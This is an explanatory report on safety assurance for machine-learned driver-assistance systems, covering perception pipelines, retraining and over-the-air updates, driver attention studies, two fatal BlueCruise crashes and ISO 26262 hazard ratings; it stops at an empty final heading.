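# Safety assurance for machine-learned driver assistance when the software keeps changing

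## What do driver-assistance systems do, and where do they use machine learning?

A driver-assistance system helps a person drive a car while that person stays responsible for it. Some systems act for a second or two in an emergency, while others steer or hold a speed for hours. Nearly all of them need a description of the road around the car, and many manufacturers get that description from neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Manufacturers keep retraining these networks and sending the new versions to customers' cars.

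### What the system does and what the driver does

Automatic emergency braking, the most familiar emergency function, applies the brakes when sensors and software detect that the car could hit something in its path, even if the driver does nothing. Adaptive cruise control runs continuously, working the accelerator and brakes to keep to a speed and following distance that the driver picks. Lane centring also runs continuously, steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British Standards Institution (BSI), defines lane-keeping assist as steering only when the car is about to leave its lane.

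A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver supervises constantly. Level 2 is part of the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard that the engineering society SAE International maintains. The examples below come from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that explains the scale to the public.

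| Level | SAE name | What the feature does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises | Both at the same time |
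| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives in limited conditions | Need not take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives in all conditions | Need not take over | A driverless taxi that can go anywhere |

SAE International sorts features by the role they leave to the human. Emergency braking is automatic but is classed as Level 0, because a momentary intervention does not change that role. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single trip. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

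Responsibility for driving shifts from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, only automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) may let the driver disengage from the task, because only an automated system must handle every reasonably expected situation in its operating conditions without the driver's help. Separate rules cover automated driving, and a UN forum approved the first global set in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

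A product at a low level of automation can still be complex. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes, responds to traffic lights, goes round roundabouts and turns at junctions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence supporting the company's application for European approval, classes it as Level 2 because it is designed for a driver who watches the road and steps in. Driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, uses a cabin camera and a torque sensor. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car slows to a stop.

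### From one camera image to the brakes

In the traditional, modular design, engineers split the driving task into parts and specify what passes between them. Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead. A camera records an image as a grid of numbers giving brightness and colour.

The detector works on this grid and is usually a neural network. It typically outputs a bounding box and a class label, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026). Here that means a rectangle around one part of the image and the label "pedestrian". Most detectors also give each box a score, and engineers set a threshold below which the software discards the box. The detector is an example of learned perception, which is software that engineers train on data to turn sensor signals into a description of the road.

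A box in a single image shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast they are moving. The tracker matches boxes across successive images, and if the pedestrian's box shifts a little to the left each time, it can estimate the person's walking speed and direction. Radar, where the car has it, measures distance and speed more directly. Many systems then add a prediction step, which projects everyone's movement a few seconds ahead.

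Planning then sets the car's own path and speed. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5), about 19 metres, to stop. It therefore has to start braking within the first 21 of the 40 metres, or within roughly a second and a half of the pedestrian appearing. Control, the last part, converts the planned deceleration into brake pressure and adjusts the pressure as the car slows.

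*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes much the same chain, and notes that engineers can debug each component separately and replace one without replacing the others. Machine learning is most established in detection. Planning may use hand-written rules, a numerical search for the best path, or another neural network, while control is mostly conventional engineering.

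A missed detection occurs when the detector gives no output for a real object. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the tracker receives no box, the planner plans for an empty road, and the car does not brake. A false detection occurs when the detector gives an output for an object that is not there. The shadow of a bridge on a motorway might produce a box labelled "vehicle". The car then brakes hard on an open road, and the driver behind may run into it. In both cases, the planner can be working as its engineers intended, but from a wrong description of the road.

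How long an error lasts also matters. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system runs at 36 cycles a second. At that rate, about fifty images arrive in the second and a half before braking must begin. A tracker can fill in one missing box among fifty, but successive images are nearly alike, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will often miss them in the next. Engineers can reduce false braking by requiring, say, five detections in a row, but at 50 km/h the car travels almost two metres in the time those five images take. Lowering the score threshold instead reduces missed detections but increases false ones.

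### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a network trained to turn sensor input into a driving path, without separately specified perception and planning parts. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and its output indicated how sharply to turn. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial shift toward end-to-end models to version 12 of Tesla's system, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++.

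Engineers have good reasons for the change. A planner that receives only a box labelled "pedestrian" has no way to determine whether the person is looking at a phone or turning towards the kerb. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the wider point in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a detector for a score that has little to do with good planning. Training the whole system to produce a good final path avoids that mismatch.

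A model that maps the image straight to a path has no intermediate outputs for engineers to specify and test. In a modular system, engineers can require the detector to find a standing adult at 60 metres in daylight, collect labelled images of standing adults at that distance, and count the failures. In a model without modules, they can inspect only the path, and there is rarely one right path, because a car may pass a parked van at several acceptable distances and speeds. Kapse observes that when the path is bad, engineers often struggle to find the source of the error, whereas in a modular system they can trace it to a module.

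This contrast is less clear in current products and research than in theory. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that omit the intermediate steps from those that train the network on side tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. Guan and colleagues go further, arguing that many modern end-to-end systems keep plenty of internal structure and that the difference lies in how engineers train and evaluate it. UniAD, an influential research model, still has detection, tracking and prediction stages, but its designers organised all of them around the final plan. Engineers can test the outputs of these stages, but a correct box on the screen is weaker evidence than in a modular system because the path may also depend on internal signals that the box does not capture.

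### Training, retraining and updates

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets the weights. For a detector, people first mark the objects in a large collection of images. The training software then runs the network on the images, computes a measure of error called the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

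Here w is one weight, L is the loss, the fraction is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step many times.

End-to-end models are trained the same way, but with a different target. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the target is what human drivers did in recorded traffic. The second, reinforcement learning, uses rare and difficult situations from the fleet and from simulation, and rewards the model for outcomes such as larger safety margins. Customers' cars keep supplying data for further training. Rivian, an American manufacturer, fits its cars with a recorder that selects and uploads unusual events. Its engineers retrain the model, compress it to run on the car's computer, and release it as an over-the-air update, which is software sent wirelessly to cars after sale.

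Retraining differs from editing code in how far a change reaches. A toy detector with two weights illustrates this (all figures are assumed). It scores an object by adding 2 × its contrast with the background to 1 × how upright its shape is, and reports anything scoring above 1.9. After it misses a pedestrian at night, the engineers add night images and retrain it, which changes the weights from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2.

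| Object | Contrast | Upright shape | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at night | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 (missed) | 2.0 (detected) |
| Cyclist by day | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 (detected) | 1.8 (missed) |

The engineers changed the daytime cyclist's score unintentionally. The system uses the same two weights to score both objects, so they could not adjust the weights for one without affecting the other. If they had instead written a line of code that lowers the threshold to 1.2 at night, the pedestrian's score of 1.3 would have been enough, and the daytime cyclist's score and threshold would not have changed. Editing a line of code can also affect distant parts of a program that depend on it, but an engineer can usually trace those dependencies by reading the program.

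Real networks have far too many weights to read that way. Even ALVINN, with 1,217 input units, 29 in the middle and 46 at the output, has about 36,600 connections if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Alpamayo, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has on the order of 10 billion parameters, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Most outputs will barely change after a modest round of retraining, and more data usually improves most of them. Engineers have to test the network to find out which ones got worse.

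A modular design limits how far the effects of a change spread, but does not stop them from spreading. If a manufacturer retrains only the detector, the planner's code stays the same, but the planner now receives different boxes. In an end-to-end model that the manufacturer trains jointly, training uses the error in the final path to correct layers back to those that process the raw image, so one round of training can alter every stage.

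### The vocabulary of safety

Engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard for no reason. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Braking hard for no reason is a smaller risk on an empty road than in dense motorway traffic, even when the software fault is the same.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and light, for which the manufacturer designed the system. For Level 2 systems, the corresponding term in UNECE's regulation is "system boundaries". Writing these limits down is easier than building a car that can detect in use that it has crossed them.

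Verification checks a system against its written requirements, and validation checks whether the finished product does what its makers intended. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the requirement for a detector covers only standing adults, and the detector finds every one of them in the test images, so it passes verification. If it then misses people in wheelchairs, the product fails validation, because its purpose was to avoid hitting people, including those the requirement left out.

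A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the emergency brake, it might combine the list of hazards, the detector's test results, track trials and records from the road, with reasoning that connects each to the claim. The claim applies to a particular system, including the weights of any neural network it contains.

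## Why treat them as safety-critical if a good-enough system already helps?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure someone. Building one takes more time and money than building a car radio, because engineers have to do more testing and documentation and justify more of their decisions. A manufacturer of driver assistance could object that its product helps a person who is driving anyway, so even a mediocre version should leave that person better off than none.

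### The case for a cheap, imperfect system

The objection is strongest when a cheaper system would reach many more cars. If one car in 1,000 has a serious rear-end crash each year, a cheap system that prevents 30% of those crashes and reaches 3 million cars prevents 900 a year. A near-perfect system that prevents 90% of them, but costs so much that only 300,000 buyers choose it, prevents 270. The cheap system prevents more than three times as many crashes, and much of the benefit goes to people who could not have afforded the better one.

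Manufacturers are already putting these systems in cheaper vehicles. Ford will introduce the next generation of BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, on an electric pickup that costs about $30,000 (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*). Drivers have covered 1 billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in five years (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

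The argument also relies on the driver. If automatic emergency braking fails to react to a pedestrian, a driver who is watching the road can still stop, as they would in a car without the system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, relied on driver supervision when it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, proper use of driver assistance improves road safety, and strict, continuous monitoring of the driver makes Tesla's system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems.

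That a good-enough system already helps is a good argument for emergency functions. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, note that cars with crash-avoidance systems repeatedly show significantly lower crash rates than cars without them. They distinguish those systems from cruise control and lane centring, which manufacturers offer mainly for comfort, and they consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with Level 2 assistance. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the safety record of emergency braking to defend a system that steers for long periods.

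### Harm that the system adds

Some errors endanger people who would otherwise have been safe. A car may brake on a motorway when the road ahead is clear because it mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, which a human driver would not do. Lane centring that follows the wrong painted line can steer a car out of its lane. The driver is a weaker safeguard against these errors than against a missed pedestrian, because there may be nothing to correct until the car is already doing something dangerous. If it stops suddenly, the car behind may hit it before the driver can override the braking.

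Manufacturers know this and accept more of one kind of error to reduce another. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates crashes, gives an example in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even one that the sensors have detected. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph limit. Ford's choice reduced false braking, which drivers could not prevent, but left them to brake for stationary vehicles themselves, which they could do only if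 they were watching the road.

Other crashes have also involved stopped vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into comma.ai and its openpilot software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). In two other fatal US crashes, the Teslas using driver assistance were themselves stopped in live traffic lanes (Popa, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026). Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars.

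A net benefit can also hide new victims. If a system prevents 100 deaths a year among people in cars and causes 20 among pedestrians, the national total falls by 80 but doesn't show the 20 added deaths. None of those pedestrians bought the system, read its manual or could switch it off. In the two BlueCruise crashes the NTSB investigated, all three people who died were driving the cars that the Fords struck or pushed into. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

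A defender of the cheap system can rightly say that withdrawing it would lose 100 lives to save 20. That justifies having the system rather than none, but the manufacturer can also compare it with the same system after engineers have found and fixed the cause of the 20 deaths. Treating the product as safety-critical commits the manufacturer to looking for that cause even when the system saves lives overall.

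### Counting errors across a fleet

Wide use multiplies a system's errors as well as its benefits. If 3 million cars each drive 10,000 miles a year with the system on, they cover 30 billion miles. At one dangerous error per 10 million miles, that is 3,000 dangerous errors a year. If drivers catch 99% of them, they still miss 30 a year.

Now assume that an update halves the errors, and that drivers, finding the car more dependable, watch it a little less and catch 97%.

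| Assumed figures | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Dangerous errors | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that drivers catch | 99% | 97% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 30 | 45 |

The software is twice as good and the number of uncaught errors has risen by half. A fall from 99% to 97% sounds slight, but the share that drivers miss has tripled, from 1% to 3%. In general:

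uncaught errors = miles × errors per mile × share that drivers miss

Halving the errors per mile reduces the number that drivers miss only if the share they miss stays below twice what it was. Here, drivers would have to catch more than 98% of the errors.

A person driving 10,000 miles a year would meet a dangerous error once in 1,000 years before the update and once in 2,000 years after it, so almost no driver in this fleet would ever see a reason to keep watching. But the whole fleet would cover BlueCruise's billion miles in about 12 days, so errors too rare for any one driver to notice would still occur every day.

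The calculation leaves out the crashes that the system prevents. If the update prevents more than 15 additional crashes as serious as the results of the 15 extra uncaught errors, it still reduces harm overall. Many uncaught errors cause no physical harm. The result depends most on the assumed fall from 99% to 97%, so it matters whether drivers actually watch less.

### Do drivers keep watching?

Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent two Volvo S90s to 29 volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts coded the video for visual-manual activity, such as handling a phone, eating, grooming or using the car's screen. The analysis covered about 8,600 miles on motorway-type roads.

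Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, without the researchers asking them to. The first update kept the steering assistance active in places where it used to disengage, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers therefore grouped the drivers by software version. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on visual-manual activity.

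| Software in the car | Weeks 1–2, unassisted | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, unassisted | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

For the first two weeks, the 20 drivers with the earlier software were less busy with other things when using Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. The pattern reversed in the next two weeks, so a manufacturer that ran only a two-week trial could have concluded that its system made people more attentive.

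With the original software, time on other activities rose from 5.7% to 18.8%, a factor of 3.3. If missed errors rose in the same proportion, a catch rate of 99% would fall to 96.7%, close to the assumed 97%. The software had not changed in those four weeks, so familiarity alone might produce such a fall. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in odds that runs from 0.96 (no increase) to 11.2. With the software after the first update, the rise was statistically significant, but those ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours in the second two weeks.

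The highest figures come from the drivers who had both updates. The NTSB cites this research as evidence that later systems with longer continuous steering led to more secondary activity, but the researchers were more cautious. For the last nine drivers, they had also changed the recruitment rules, to favour people who drove a lot on highways, and the training, which now stressed the system's benefits instead of its limits. Reagan said the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software explained the differences, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), also raises the possibility that long experience of roads where the system works well encourages distraction from the start.

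IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the likelihood of driver disengagement under Pilot Assist more than doubled over a month, and that drivers who had grown used to the system were over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. This often-quoted earlier result is not independent evidence, because the study used an earlier version of the data from the ten drivers with the original software.

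Klauer, Dunn and colleagues provide separate support in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, a study of everyday driving. They found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when a Level 2 system was active than when it was available but off. However, drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy, and easy roads encourage distraction even without it.

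Some evidence points the other way. Reagan and colleagues cite McDonnell and colleagues (2023), who measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks of using Level 2 cars. After the six weeks, workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving. Reagan and colleagues also concede that eating a sandwich should, all else being equal, be safer in a car that is holding its lane than in one that is not. It is still an open question whether the help from the system outweighs the extra distraction.

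### Can drivers take over in time?

A driver who is eating may still look up in time, so distraction is only a rough guide to how many errors drivers catch. Takeover experiments are more direct, because researchers make the automation fail and record what the driver does. Reagan and colleagues describe one by Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in which drivers took up other tasks and then did not recover when the automation failed unexpectedly, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for failures.

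Watching the road may not be enough either. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018), subtitled "Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel", on drivers who detect a hazard ahead but expect the automation to deal with it. Neither a camera that checks gaze nor a sensor that checks the steering wheel would flag such a driver.

Over-reliance, which means trusting a system beyond what it can do, varies with the product. In a survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable doing this also reported doing more things other than driving.

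None of this gives a catch rate that an engineer could use in the fleet calculation, because an experimenter has to stage a failure within an hour or so, while the assumed fleet has one every 10 million miles. It is fairly clear, though, that experiments overestimate how often drivers catch failures. A driver who has gone years without a failure has more reason to expect the car to cope than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching.

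### Two BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and avoided the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. Data that the NTSB recovered showed no braking or evasive steering by the Ford or its driver before the crash.

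The driver had been following navigation directions to a charging station. The camera on the steering column recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Ford's driver monitoring gave a warning after a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. The driver counted as attentive under that rule, and the software recorded him as such with medium to high confidence, although the NTSB calculates that he had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

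Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both drivers. The Ford was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The monitoring camera recorded her as facing the windscreen for the last five seconds. When NTSB investigators put another person in the same position, with a phone on top of the steering wheel, the software classed every look at the phone as a look at the road.

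The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to over-reliance on the system. It also found that the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking likely could not handle a stationary car at night and at highway speed. Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for a stopped vehicle either. That left the driver as the only safeguard, although BlueCruise nominally had several others.

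In a statement to CNN that KTVZ carried, Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Shepardson adds that Ford promised to seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, and that NHTSA has three BlueCruise investigations pending. Ford's statement is consistent with all of the NTSB's findings. The system worked as its engineers had designed it to, and three people died in a situation that the design left the driver to handle.

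Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise does more harm than good. A drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone might have hit those cars without any assistance. A system's presence in a fatal crash also does not prove that it was steering. NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in another fatal crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). But the BlueCruise crashes do show how several weak safeguards can fail together, and how a driver can meet a monitoring system's requirements while hardly looking at the road.

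### What driver monitoring achieves

Monitoring changes what drivers do. IIHS describes a study in which 14 people who had never used Level 2 assistance drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only through a torque sensor in the steering wheel. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and typically responded within three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated. In 16 of those cases, Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip, and one person accounted for 12 of these lockouts.

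Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. Around the time of the reminders, drivers also looked away more, did other things more and took both hands off the wheel more often. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn the change into attentive driving. A manufacturer that judged its monitoring by escalated warnings alone would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in inattentive behaviour around the reminders.

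Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, has better rules. It gives top ratings only to cars whose cameras track the driver's eyes. Its protocol requires a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, and also when short glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road each lasted less than half a second, so a monitor built to this protocol might well have warned him again. Another warning might not have been enough, since Ford's system had already warned him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, and he had gone back to the screen.

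Drivers also stay more engaged when they share the steering with the car, according to research cited by the NTSB, because such systems hold the lane less precisely and drivers can feel the imperfection. An engineer who measured only lane-keeping accuracy would remove that imperfection as a flaw. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

This evidence gives some support to RDW's confidence in strict monitoring, but RDW's comparison is with other driver-assistance systems, not with a person driving unaided. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, disputes the wider claim of a safety benefit, calling RDW's statement "difficult to reconcile with the current evidence base" in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Professor Carsten, quoted in ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving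 probe should be a wake-up call for Europe*, wants independent evidence that drivers fully understand the limits of these systems before regulators allow the systems to do more. The Volvo and Tesla studies support that caution more than RDW's optimism, though both are small and neither measured crashes.

### When an update changes the car

Drivers learn a system's limits mostly by using it. Someone whose car stops assisting with steering at every motorway exit learns to take the wheel there. Researchers call this understanding of what a system does, and when it fails, a mental model, and a software update can suddenly make it wrong.

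The Volvo study suggests how little information a driver may get about an update. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the updates but gave little detail about what they changed. A researcher who already knew the cars took one for a drive and noticed that the steering now stayed on past exits without lane lines, in tunnels and through curves. An ordinary owner would have had to discover these changes while driving in traffic.

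The most direct research on the subject is Kim's (2024) University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*. Kim found that people who had tried a new collision warning and intervention system were more confident that they understood it but did not understand it any better. People who had tried a new system that controlled the driving continuously did understand it better, though they were not necessarily more confident. Drivers also understood a new system better when it shared features with the old one, while inconsistencies between the two made it harder to understand.

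The finding on collision systems is more worrying for safety. Such a system acts so rarely that a short trial teaches a driver little about its limits, yet the driver's confidence still rises. But Kim measured understanding and confidence, not how people responded to a hazard on the road. How often drivers miss errors in the weeks after an update is still largely unknown.

Advice to owners covers only part of the problem. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, warns that an update may reset settings to their defaults, and its experts recommend that drivers check afterwards what has changed. Drivers can check settings on a screen, but no menu lists changes in a retrained detector that now finds more pedestrians at night and misses some cyclists by day, and the manufacturer may not have a full list of those changes either.

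Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, propose a way to judge when an update calls for more driver education. They draw the components of a driver-assistance system as a network, add the driver as one more point, and measure how strongly the points connect. The method suits an update that adds a feature or gives the driver a new task. But retraining can change which objects the car brakes for while leaving every component and connection in place, so the network could look the same before and after.

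## What do the safety standards ask for, and where does machine learning fit badly?

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for driver assistance. ISO 26262 covers harm from electrical and electronic malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning. Most of the trouble with neural networks arises because ISO 26262 was written for software that people program line by line.

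### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase, in which engineers define the item, such as an emergency brake, and analyse its hazards before designing the system. They list the ways the function could go wrong, combine each with a driving situation, and give every combination three ratings.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, describes how often a car is in that situation, not how often the system fails. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together the ratings set the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strictly engineers must develop the function. QM ("quality management") is the rating below A and requires only ordinary good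 engineering practice.

Engineers look the level up in a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut. If no rating is zero, add the three class numbers:

S + E + C = 10 → D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → QM

Only one of the 36 possible combinations reaches 10. Lowering any rating by one class therefore takes a hazard out of ASIL D.

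If a car brakes hard on a clear motorway, the car behind may hit it fast enough to kill someone (S3). Motorway driving is common (E4) and nobody has time to do much about the braking (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D. Analysts can reasonably differ on this rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) rates some kinds of unintended braking ASIL C and some unwanted deceleration ASIL D.

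Failing to brake for a pedestrian is just as severe, and town driving is just as common, but controllability is harder to judge. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake with a learned detector, treats a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. It treats "ghost braking", its term for braking at nothing, as barely controllable.

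| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded hard braking on a motorway | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Missed pedestrian, driver watching the road | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
| Missed pedestrian, driver looking elsewhere | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |

### The driver in the rating

The last two rows of the table describe the same pedestrian and the same failure, and changing only the assumption about the driver moves the hazard by two levels.

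*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models do hazard analysis, includes a similar case. A car is slowing at 40 km/h towards an urban junction, and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated it S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B. The language model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which raised the result to ASIL D. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because the distance gives the driver a realistic chance to avoid the person.

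The arithmetic supports the experts if the driver is watching the road. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves the driver nearly 21 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to start braking. But in the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise driver looked at the central screen for 1.6 seconds at a stretch. A driver who began a glance that long as the pedestrian stepped out would have about a quarter of a second left to notice and react, so C3 is the better rating for that driver.

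*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* defines controllability by what an average driver in suitable condition and with normal training can do. Under rough guidance in an annex to ISO 26262, a hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 below that. In the earlier fleet example, the assumed share of errors that drivers caught fell from 99% to 97%. Under this guidance, a drop of that size would move the missed-pedestrian hazard from C1 to C2 and from ASIL B to ASIL C.

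According to the same paper, the controllability rating generally rises to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because there may be nobody able to take control. A manufacturer that sells its product as Level 2 can therefore justify a lower ASIL than it could for the same detector in a Level 3 car. ISO 26262 offers a way to correct for this, because it also requires manufacturers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Analysts can rate the hazard once for a driver who is watching and once for a driver who is not, and keep the higher ASIL. The volunteers in the Volvo study often did other things with Pilot Assist on, so it would be hard to argue that an inattentive driver is unforeseeable.

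The C1 rating is easier to defend for emergency braking alone, because there the driver is already steering and working the pedals.

### From safety goals to tests

Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety goal for each hazard with an ASIL, and the goal has the same level as the hazard. A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest of their levels. SMIRK's designers used a single requirement for both hazards, that the system brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian.

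Engineers then break the goal down into requirements for the system, its software, the software's architecture and finally its individual units. They test in the reverse order, checking each unit against its own design, then the assembled software against the architecture, then the finished car against the safety goal. They draw the process as a V, with design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right.

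The ASIL decides which methods they should use along the way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce some of the recommendations for handling errors from the first edition of the standard:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced function) | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
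| Independent parallel redundancy (a second, separate channel for the same job) | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

At ASIL D the standard highly recommends a second, independent way of detecting the pedestrian, while at ASIL B it makes no recommendation for or against it. An engineer who rates the hazard C1 because the driver will be watching may therefore also be deciding that the car needs only one detector.

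The ratings also require engineers to work harder to prevent ghost braking, rated D, than missed pedestrians, rated B. The easiest way to prevent ghost braking is to make the system slower to brake, which makes it more likely to miss a pedestrian. Ford's decision not to have its cruise control slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph fits this pattern, though nothing public shows that an ASIL rating was the reason.

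### What a neural network breaks

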